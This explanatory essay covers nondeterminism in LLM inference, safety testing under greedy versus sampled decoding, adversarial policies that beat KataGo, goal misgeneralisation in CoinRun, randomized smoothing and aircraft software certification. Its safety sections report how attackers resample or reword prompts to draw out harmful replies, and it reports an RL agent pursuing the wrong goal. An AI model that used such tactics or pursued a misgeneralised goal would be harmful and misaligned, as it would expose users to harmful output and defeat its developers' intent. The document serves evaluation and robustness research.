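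If a frozen neural network with millions of parameters had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, investigators could still reproduce the mistake, provided they had saved the radar data, the network and the software that ran it. Exact repetition can be harder for large language models on shared servers. The investigators could then change one input at a time, such as by adding a working IFF reply or making the descent shallower, and see when the network stopped reporting a missile. If the network was deterministic, any difference in its answer would come from the change they had made.

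A learned network's mistake would be harder to explain. Investigators could trace every multiplication and still find no single error like the truncated value of 0.1 that accounted for the whole 1991 failure. Experiments might show that the network mistook steeply descending aircraft for missiles, but not which other aircraft it would misclassify. The British inquiry into the 2003 failure could recommend tighter classification criteria because the Patriot's criteria were explicit. Engineers would have to infer a network's rule from its behaviour, and their description might be correct only for the cases they had tried.

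A correction to the network would also be harder to check. Engineers could retrain it on examples of descending Tornados, but that might also make it worse at recognising real missiles, so they would need to test it again across its whole operating domain. GAO could check the clock correction with a few calculations. Conventional patches can also go wrong, as the unfinished change to the Patriot's clock routine did, but a programmer can at least search the code for places where the new routine is missing.

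Engineers could also leave the network unchanged and add a hand-written rule, such as one against firing at anything below a certain speed. Investigators could read and check that rule, but it would prevent only the mistakes that someone had anticipated.

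## Language models at temperature zero

A large language model with frozen parameters often produces different text from the same prompt, even at temperature zero. At this setting the software uses greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, but the arithmetic behind the scores varies slightly with how busy the server is. Engineers now know how to remove this variation, though doing so slows the model down and does not necessarily make it safer to rely on.

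### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which the computer rounds up to 1.0078125. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1.0016, which it rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

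The score of a single token depends on an enormous number of additions, and rounding can make their result depend on their order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this order usually changes because of the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. A popular explanation is that outputs vary because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models, finish in an unpredictable order. The article argues that this is mostly wrong. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

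*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a GPU that has two processing units and must add up rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, containing a, b, c and d, the GPU splits it to keep both units busy. One unit computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds from left to right. The GPU therefore computes the same row as (a + b) + (c + d) on a quiet server and as ((a + b) + c) + d on a busy one.

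Someone who could see every request in the batch could fairly call the server deterministic, since the same set of requests gives the same results. An individual user cannot see or control the other requests, so the variation in output appears random to that user, much as it does with a hidden seed.

These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 next-token choices, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. Only 62 choices (0.19%) changed, and in every case the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the one-at-a-time run produced the same choices.

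If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of flipping to a different one, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one flip. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two texts can diverge widely after a flip. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's two most probable next words were "know" and "have". One hardware set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

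### A thousand questions about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model with 235 billion parameters. Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true and the difference did no harm. In a system that acts on its own text, a similar difference might determine whether it issues a refund.

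The company fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fixed order is sometimes slower because the GPU can no longer split the work to suit the current load. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds on an improved one.

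### Hardware and software changes

Conditions other than batch size can also alter a greedy answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, one such model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

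The 9-point figure is partly due to the small size of the test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Nine points is still a large variation for a score that many researchers report from a single greedy run. Switching to 32-bit numbers removed the variation on AIME and cut it to 0.12 points on the larger set. This takes more memory and computation, so Yuan and colleagues also propose storing the parameters in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

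A change in the serving software can have a similar effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, replaced one package for computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, with another that implements the same mathematics. The text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% in reruns with the same package. One model's accuracy on 256 school mathematics problems was 90.2% with the first package and 92.6% with the second, a net difference of about six problems. Most of the changes in text therefore probably did not affect whether the answer was right. But if a regulator approved only the parameters, an operator could still change the system's answers by updating other software.

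Testers can also miss the problem by accident if they happen to use an input length at which it doesn't occur. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, in one small model, batching changed the scores at about 54% of steps with 384-token inputs in batches of 8 or 16, but at no steps with 512-token inputs.

### Cheaper repeatability

The slowdown from making inference deterministic has shrunk since the first fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, compared with 61.5% for the improved version from Thinking Machines Lab.

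Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slow routines by keeping the batch the same size. Their system processes each new prompt by itself. While generating answers, it fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries, so the GPU always processes the same shape and adds numbers in the same order. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with this method. Repeatability is guaranteed only while the hardware, software versions and number format stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text quickly and then checks it against a repeatable calculation, but only for requests that need repeatable answers, so other requests on the same server avoid the extra computation.

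Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead, so that it would have fewer near-ties to flip. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = L_CE + λ × max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

L_CE is the standard error measure for next-token prediction, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the highest and second-highest scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if ℓ₁ exceeds ℓ₂ by at least the margin m. This margin is twice the size of a near-worst-case rounding disturbance, because such a disturbance could lower ℓ₁ and raise ℓ₂ by its full size.

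Training reduced the share of answers that differed between single and batched runs from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the margin. The remaining flips were just as easy to trigger as before, because training reduced the number of near-ties without shrinking the rounding errors. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and the benefit hardly carried over to text unlike the training data. At best, training a model to be more decisive makes repeatable answers easier to achieve, but guaranteeing them still requires making the arithmetic repeatable.

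### Small changes of wording

Even if a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, its operator knows only the answers to prompts that someone has already tried. Users rarely type exactly those prompts, and changing one word in a question can change a deterministic model's answer.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, tested how rewording affects accuracy on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They rewrote the items in three ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrases, small edits such as synonyms or a change of tense, and rewrites meant to confuse a model. They then divided the average accuracy on the rewritten items by the accuracy on the originals. With greedy decoding, Anthropic's Claude had ratios between 0.79 and 0.82. At 0.8, a model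 that scored 90% on the original items would average 72% on the rewritten ones.

The same model had ratios of 0.85 to 0.91 when its answer to each item was the majority of ten sampled answers. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that greedy decoding makes models brittle. But much of the gain could come from voting, because the other answers can outvote an unlucky one. A product that gave each user a single sampled answer would not get that benefit. The figures also need some caution because captions elsewhere in the paper describe results as simulated.

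The basic finding is still plausible given the rounding experiments. If a rounding error in the last digit can flip a near-tie between tokens, so can changing a word, which usually moves the scores much further. Batch-invariant arithmetic removes the rounding differences but not the effect of changing a word.

### Rare dangerous answers

The main argument of *Stochastic CHAOS* is that determinism can make a dangerous model look safe. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Let q be the total probability of harmful replies to a given prompt. A greedy test shows only one reply, so if that reply is harmless, the tester records no risk at all, whatever the value of q. But if people use the model with sampling and draw k replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

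1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1% and 16 replies, that is about 15%.

Using prompts designed to extract harmful content, Joshi and colleagues compare the share for which the greedy answer is harmful with the share for which at least one of eight sampled answers is. These shares are 60% and 75% for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. They are 6% and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 3% and 28% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy tests miss more of the risk in more capable models.

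These numbers don't support that conclusion. The table's caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", so the numbers are better read as an illustration than as measurements. The table also compares one attempt with eight. A model that gave a harmful reply 4% of the time on every prompt would score about 4% with one sampled answer and 28% with eight, which nearly matches the DeepSeek result without any greedy decoding.

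It is fairer to compare one greedy answer with one sampled answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) includes such tests on older Llama models. For one chat model, the rate of harmful replies per answer changed little as the temperature rose, although a smaller model in the same family showed a clearer increase. The distribution of harm across prompts changed more. At higher temperatures, fewer prompts had essentially no chance of a harmful reply, so the risk spread over more prompts and counting the worst of many attempts produced very high totals.

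Other studies do support a more modest version of the argument:

- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The rate at which answers flipped between refusing and complying was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature zero, where some of the flips may have come from the arithmetic.
- *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful replies at every temperature tested, including cautious settings, and warns that three or fewer samples per prompt can miss them.
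- *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test of 50 plainly worded harmful requests, with 100 sampled answers to each. Manual checking found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. One automatic scoring method put the figure at 100%, because it also counted incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

A single test often misses rare harmful answers. Whether determinism is responsible depends on how people use the model afterwards. If a company tests with greedy decoding but releases a product that samples, it has tested a different system from the one it released. If the product also uses greedy decoding and its arithmetic is repeatable, a prompt that got a harmless reply in the test will always get that same reply.

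### One in a thousand, and 51%

The table shows what would happen if people sent exactly the same prompt a million times, with sampling at temperature 1. For this prompt, one choice between two tokens determines whether the reply is harmful.

| Probability of the harmful reply | One greedy test | Harmful replies in a million greedy uses | Expected harmful replies in a million sampled uses |
|---|---|---|---|
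| 0.1% | Harmless | 0 | 1,000 |
| 51% | Harmful | 1,000,000 | 510,000 |

In the first row, the greedy test badly misleads anyone who plans to use sampling. Even a sampled test needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of showing the harmful reply at least once. For deployment, greedy decoding is the safer choice here because it removes the harmful reply completely.

In the second row, greedy decoding turns a slight tendency into a certainty, which nearly doubles the number of harmful replies. Every copy of the system makes the same mistake, but the first test reveals it.

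Greedy decoding chooses a reply one token at a time, so the result can differ from most sampled replies. Suppose that 34% of sampled replies to a dangerous request begin with "Sure" and go on to help. The other 66% are refusals, split equally between replies that begin with "I", "Sorry" and "No". Greedy decoding would choose "Sure", the most likely first token, and help every time. A greedy answer therefore can't be assumed to show the model's typical or worst behaviour.

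Attackers can exploit both sampling and greedy decoding. With sampling, they can resend the same request until a harmful reply appears. Repeatable greedy decoding prevents this, but they can still try different wordings, and one that works once works every time. *The Instability of Safety* still recommends temperature zero for safety-critical uses because it gave the most stable behaviour. That seems reasonable for a system whose operators closely control its inputs, but the benefit is smaller for a public chatbot, where anyone can reword a request.

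### What determinism is good for

Joshi and colleagues accept that repeatable output is essential for some engineering work, including debugging. Engineers can reproduce a dangerous answer and then change the prompt one part at a time, as investigators could change the radar data for a deterministic network. LMSYS recommends its repeatable mode mainly for this kind of work.

Repeatability also helps with regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after an update to see whether anything has become worse. Zhao and colleagues cite differences of up to 70% between the best and worst scores from repeated runs that were supposed to be identical. With that much noise, a developer can't tell a harmful update from an unlucky run. If output is repeatable, any changed answer must come from the update. The change may still not matter much, since even a harmless update can alter which of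 two almost equally likely outputs the model picks. The developer would need sampled answers to see whether the underlying probabilities had moved.

Determinism is also useful to auditors. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, but an outsider can check that the declared code, data and settings produce exactly the declared model. Similarly, an inspector could check a deployed model by keeping prompts and answers from the approved version, rerunning the prompts later on the same hardware and software, and treating any mismatch as evidence that something had changed. This would reveal substitutions and unannounced updates, though an approved model could pass every time and still be unsafe.

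The last benefit is in reinforcement learning, where fast serving software usually generates a model's attempts and separate training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the model in effect learns from the attempts of a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched to the last bit. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so an exact match wasn't necessary. LMSYS later obtained identical curves from two separate training runs.

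None of these uses requires greedy decoding. SGLang's repeatable mode also covers sampling, because a user can attach a seed to each request. A tester could sample 10,000 answers, record the seeds and replay any dangerous answer exactly. This removes much of the conflict between *Stochastic CHAOS* and the engineers it criticises. *Stochastic CHAOS* objects to judging a model by one answer per prompt, which repeatable arithmetic doesn't require.

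Seeds help less with agents, which are systems in which a language model takes actions such as searching the web or editing files. Researchers measure agents' consistency over repeated runs separately. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or stop a request to another service from timing out. To replay an agent's mistake, investigators would also need a record of everything its tools returned, just as the Patriot investigators needed recordings of what the radar had detected.

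## Go programs beaten by weaker opponents

Unlike most people who reword a prompt, an opponent in a game is trying to make the model fail and can choose every move with that aim. Since 2022, researchers have used such opponents in the board game Go to test how a frozen network performs when they deliberately take it outside the situations it was trained on. In these tests, attackers that lose to human beginners have repeatedly beaten a superhuman program.

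In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. The researchers targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of KataGo's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations. Users measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

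KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play) and adjusting its parameters after each batch of games. The copies under attack had fixed parameters, but they were not strictly deterministic, because KataGo's search and choice of move can be partly random.

### Training an attacker against a fixed copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but did not look at its parameters. The attacker started as a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its results improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

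The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although after its last move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

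The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost every test game against the patched program. But when the researchers trained a new attacker the same way against the patched version, it found a different weakness, which the original KataGo also had.

| KataGo's search per move | Approximate strength | Games | Attacker's wins |
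|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top 100 in Europe | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Much stronger than the best humans | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Stronger still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Far beyond any human | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake with a million visits and reran the search with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

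The attacker beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, but it plays Go so badly that most amateurs can beat it. A public version played over 2,300 games on an online server and ranked as a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

### The ring

The second attacker wins by capturing a connected ring of KataGo's stones. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo form the ring around them. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the neighbouring points until it can capture the whole ring at once. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Novices can easily learn to defend against this trap.

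Humans can also set this trap. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the top KataGo-based program on the same server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. *Beyond the Board*, a post by the same research group, describes the people who beat Go programs this way as amateurs. The trap has also worked against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

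### Why ordinary play had not revealed it

KataGo came out in 2019, and for three years professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. A serious player has little reason to try the attacker's moves, because those moves lose against any opponent without the same weakness.

Self-play probably missed the ring for a similar reason. Both sides use the same network, so if it misjudges rings, neither side is likely to build a trap around one. Tests between versions of the program have the same limitation. The KataGo project bases its ratings on about two million games, all between its own networks, and warns that this may inflate the ratings slightly. Those games provide little evidence about a kind of position that almost never came up.

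Testing KataGo only with crude attacks would have given false reassurance. Wang and colleagues tried playing random moves near the edge and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, and neither worked well once KataGo used even a little search. Engineers can check every case for some small aircraft networks, but this is impossible for KataGo because Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states.

A measured error rate is useful as long as the situations a system faces don't depend on its weaknesses. The attacker that played KataGo deliberately shifted the distribution by steering nearly every game into a kind of position that is normally very rare.

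### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against a version using 4,096 visits. The attacker still won with rings, but built them slightly differently.

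Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's extra training, which by then included more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local way of judging whether stones were safe, which might fail for large groups.

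| Defended program | KataGo's search per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 visits | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The other three attackers used rings. Because the transformer also lost, convolutional networks are unlikely to be the main cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play.

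The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that beat the arms-race program 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. However, the last attacker from the arms race still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already encountered, which is what a fixed test suite would have measured. In the peer-reviewed version, Tseng and colleagues (2025) again concluded that none of the defences withstood attackers that adapt.

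One of their suggestions for future work is a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. This learning in use could stop the attacker from practising against an unchanging target, but the attacker would supply some of the training data, as an enemy would for weapons that learn in wartime.

Self-play has left weaknesses in other games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacked agents trained on small poker games and other tasks by blocking some of their available actions. In the largest poker game, the adversary's blocks were 4.8 times as effective as random ones, and further training did not help the agents recover. Go players cannot block an opponent's actions in this way, so this result is weaker evidence of what an ordinary opponent could do.

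### Go in 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The project has since released stronger ones, most recently in April 2026, but their ratings still come only from games between KataGo networks.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He played conventionally and received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin used a long, standard opening sequence to settle much of the board early, then protected his lead. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*.

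A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. The best player in the world, by contrast, took two stones and still lost a game. Ke made the claim in a livestream covered by 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The report doesn't name the ring trap or a particular version of a program, so it is weak evidence about the newest KataGo networks. But Pelrine's earlier win after giving a nine-stone handicap supports the general claim.

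### Competent play towards the wrong goal

KataGo lost because it misjudged the board. A frozen agent can also fail in a new situation by keeping its skills but using them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin.

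In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then stopped training the agent and put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned which one its developers wanted.

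More tests on the original levels could not have revealed the problem, because an agent with either goal would have passed. Anyone who assumed that the agent was seeking coins would have predicted its behaviour perfectly until the coin moved. The developers had the wrong description of the agent, but it was fairly predictable. Someone who knew that it simply went right could have predicted its behaviour well in both settings.

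This problem was much easier to fix than KataGo's. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another method, in which the agent keeps learning in the changed levels without any reward there. This proposed remedy is again a form of learning during use.

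The CoinRun researchers knew what to vary because they had moved the coin themselves, and nobody was looking for further weaknesses in the agent. In the KataGo arms race, the defender played 18% of its training games against attackers, far more than the 2% in CoinRun, but a new attacker still beat it.

### Matching pennies

KataGo's failures came from a fixed weakness. In some contests, being predictable is itself a weakness, even for a player who understands the game perfectly. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. Anna wins £1 from Ben if the choices match, and Ben wins £1 from Anna if they differ.

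If Anna always plays heads and Ben knows it, he plays tails and she loses every round. Alternating between heads and tails is no better once Ben has noticed the pattern. Suppose instead that she plays heads with probability p. Her average winnings per round, in pounds, are

- p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if Ben plays heads
- (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p if Ben plays tails

If Ben knows p, he can choose whichever is lower, so he can hold Anna's average to −|2p − 1|. At p = 1 she loses £1 per round, and at p = 0.6 she loses 20p. At p = 0.5 both lines equal zero, and Ben cannot change her average. Even if he knows her method completely, he gains nothing from it as long as he cannot foresee her individual choices.

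The guarantee covers only the average. Over 100 rounds, Anna will finish between about £20 down and £20 up roughly 95% of the time. She also gives up the chance to profit from Ben's mistakes, because her average stays at zero even if he always plays heads.

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the amount by which a perfect opponent can beat the fair result. Anna's exploitability is £1 per round if she always plays heads and zero if she mixes heads and tails evenly. Wang and colleagues could not calculate KataGo's exploitability, but their attackers' win rates show that it is very high.

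Randomness alone would not have prevented KataGo's losses. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player could use a fixed strategy without being exploited. Random choices are valuable when players move at the same time or hide their moves, as with patrol routes or decoys. The KataGo copies that lost already had some randomness, but it did not correct how the network evaluated rings of stones.

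### Noise with a provable guarantee

Randomness can also protect an image classifier from small, deliberate changes to its input. An attacker can often change the network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a defence that runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

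A small change to the original image barely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the most common answer has probability p_A and the next most common has probability p_B. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

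R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The proof needs no assumptions about the network, so it works even for a network that nobody can interpret. But it guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the answer, which may be wrong. It doesn't cover large changes, such as throwing a tarpaulin over a tractor. Adding noise also lowers accuracy. In the 2019 experiments with σ = 0.5, the system classified 57% of photographs correctly, and only 37% both correctly and with a guarantee against alterations up to size 1.

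In practice, nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Everyday predictions need far fewer copies, but the system gives no answer if the vote is too close. Researchers have since found further limits to the method (*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, 2022) and were still refining the estimates in 2025 (*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*).

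With unlimited noisy copies, the vote would always give the same result. Randomised smoothing therefore uses random steps to approximate a deterministic rule that is more stable than the original network. A regulation that banned all randomness would prohibit it, even though it offers a guarantee that the deterministic network alone does not.

### Predictable to the operator and to the enemy

When a system acts at random, its operator can know the odds of each action while an enemy cannot know the next one. This answers the objection that operators need to know what their system will do. Suppose a drone can guard only one of two gates each night. If it always guards the north gate, an intruder who has watched for a week will use the south one. If it chooses at random with equal odds, it will meet half of all intruders on average, whichever gate they use.

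The operator can even know tonight's gate in advance if the drone chooses it using a strong pseudo-random generator with a secret seed. Anyone who has the seed can work out the whole schedule and replay it after an accident. Without the seed, the intruder's best forecast is still 50%. Under the squared-error score that gave 0.21 for the biased coin, the drone's unpredictability is 0.25 for the intruder and zero for the operator. The software is deterministic for both, and the scores differ only because the operator knows the seed. If the enemy captures a drone with the seed still in memory, they can predict the schedule too.

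A system whose choices have known odds is acceptable only if every choice it could make is acceptable. For example, an army could reasonably let chance decide which gate a drone watches. But if the drone has a one in 10,000 chance of mistaking a bus for a tank, knowing that figure does not make the mistake acceptable.

KataGo's attackers knew more about its weakness than its developer did. After training against a fixed copy, they could predict that it would lose to a ring attack, while the developer had mainly a long record of wins. Their knowledge stayed useful because the copy never changed. An enemy who captured a drone with a frozen target recogniser could search for weaknesses in the same way, and any weakness would be present in every identical drone. This is a drawback of the uniformity that makes frozen systems easier to review and investigate.

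The owner can run the same kind of attack before release and report how much computation the attackers had and how often they won. For the arms-race version of KataGo, one such result would be a 4% win rate for an attacker at 4,096 visits, after 1,401 days of training on a single graphics processor. This result is more informative than a record of wins against ordinary opponents, but it covers only the attackers that somebody has trained. The final attacker from the arms race won far more often, even against a version with sixteen times as much search.

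## Neural networks in aircraft: collision avoidance and flight control

Attacks on KataGo could reveal weaknesses but could not rule them out. Aviation regulators want stronger evidence for software that could crash an airliner. Their methods rely on repeatable behaviour and on people being able to explain every part of a program, so the strongest case for determinism comes from aviation.

### What DO-178C asks for

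The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The worse the outcome, the more objectives the developers must meet, and the more thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
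| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every line, every outcome of every decision, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every line and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every line |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. A requirement for the aircraft, such as warning the crew before it hits the ground, leads to a requirement for the software, such as sounding an alarm when impact is less than 30 seconds away. That requirement leads to lines of code and to tests of those lines. Engineers must also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Tracing in both directions helps them find code that no requirement calls for and requirements that the code doesn't fully implement, and it might have exposed the Patriot's half-finished clock update.

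The tests depend on repeatability. A laboratory test shows that the software gave the required output for one input on one occasion, and the result applies to the aircraft only if the same software does the same thing there. Software doesn't wear out like a fuel pump, so its faults come from design and coding. DO-178C therefore requires evidence of how developers built and checked the program rather than a failure rate, because no practical amount of testing could show that the rate was low enough for the most critical functions.

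Most of these checks can be ineffective for a trained network, even a perfectly repeatable one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that the links between requirements and implementation "are broken" when a system learns its task. A designer can't derive thousands of weights from a requirement, or say which requirement a given weight serves.

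Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help much either. A small network runs as a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. A single test would normally run every line and produce both outcomes of the only interesting decision, whether a sum is negative. The developers would have full coverage but know almost nothing about how the network behaves, because that depends on the weights.

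### ACAS Xu

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises them to turn. Its developers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 small neural networks, which together took up less than three megabytes, to reproduce the table.

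In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of an early prototype of these networks. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

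These networks are about as favourable a case as a regulator could hope for, because they are tiny, frozen and deterministic, and the table shows what they are supposed to do. But they also give an answer for every point between the table's entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that it could still give wrong advice between the tested points.

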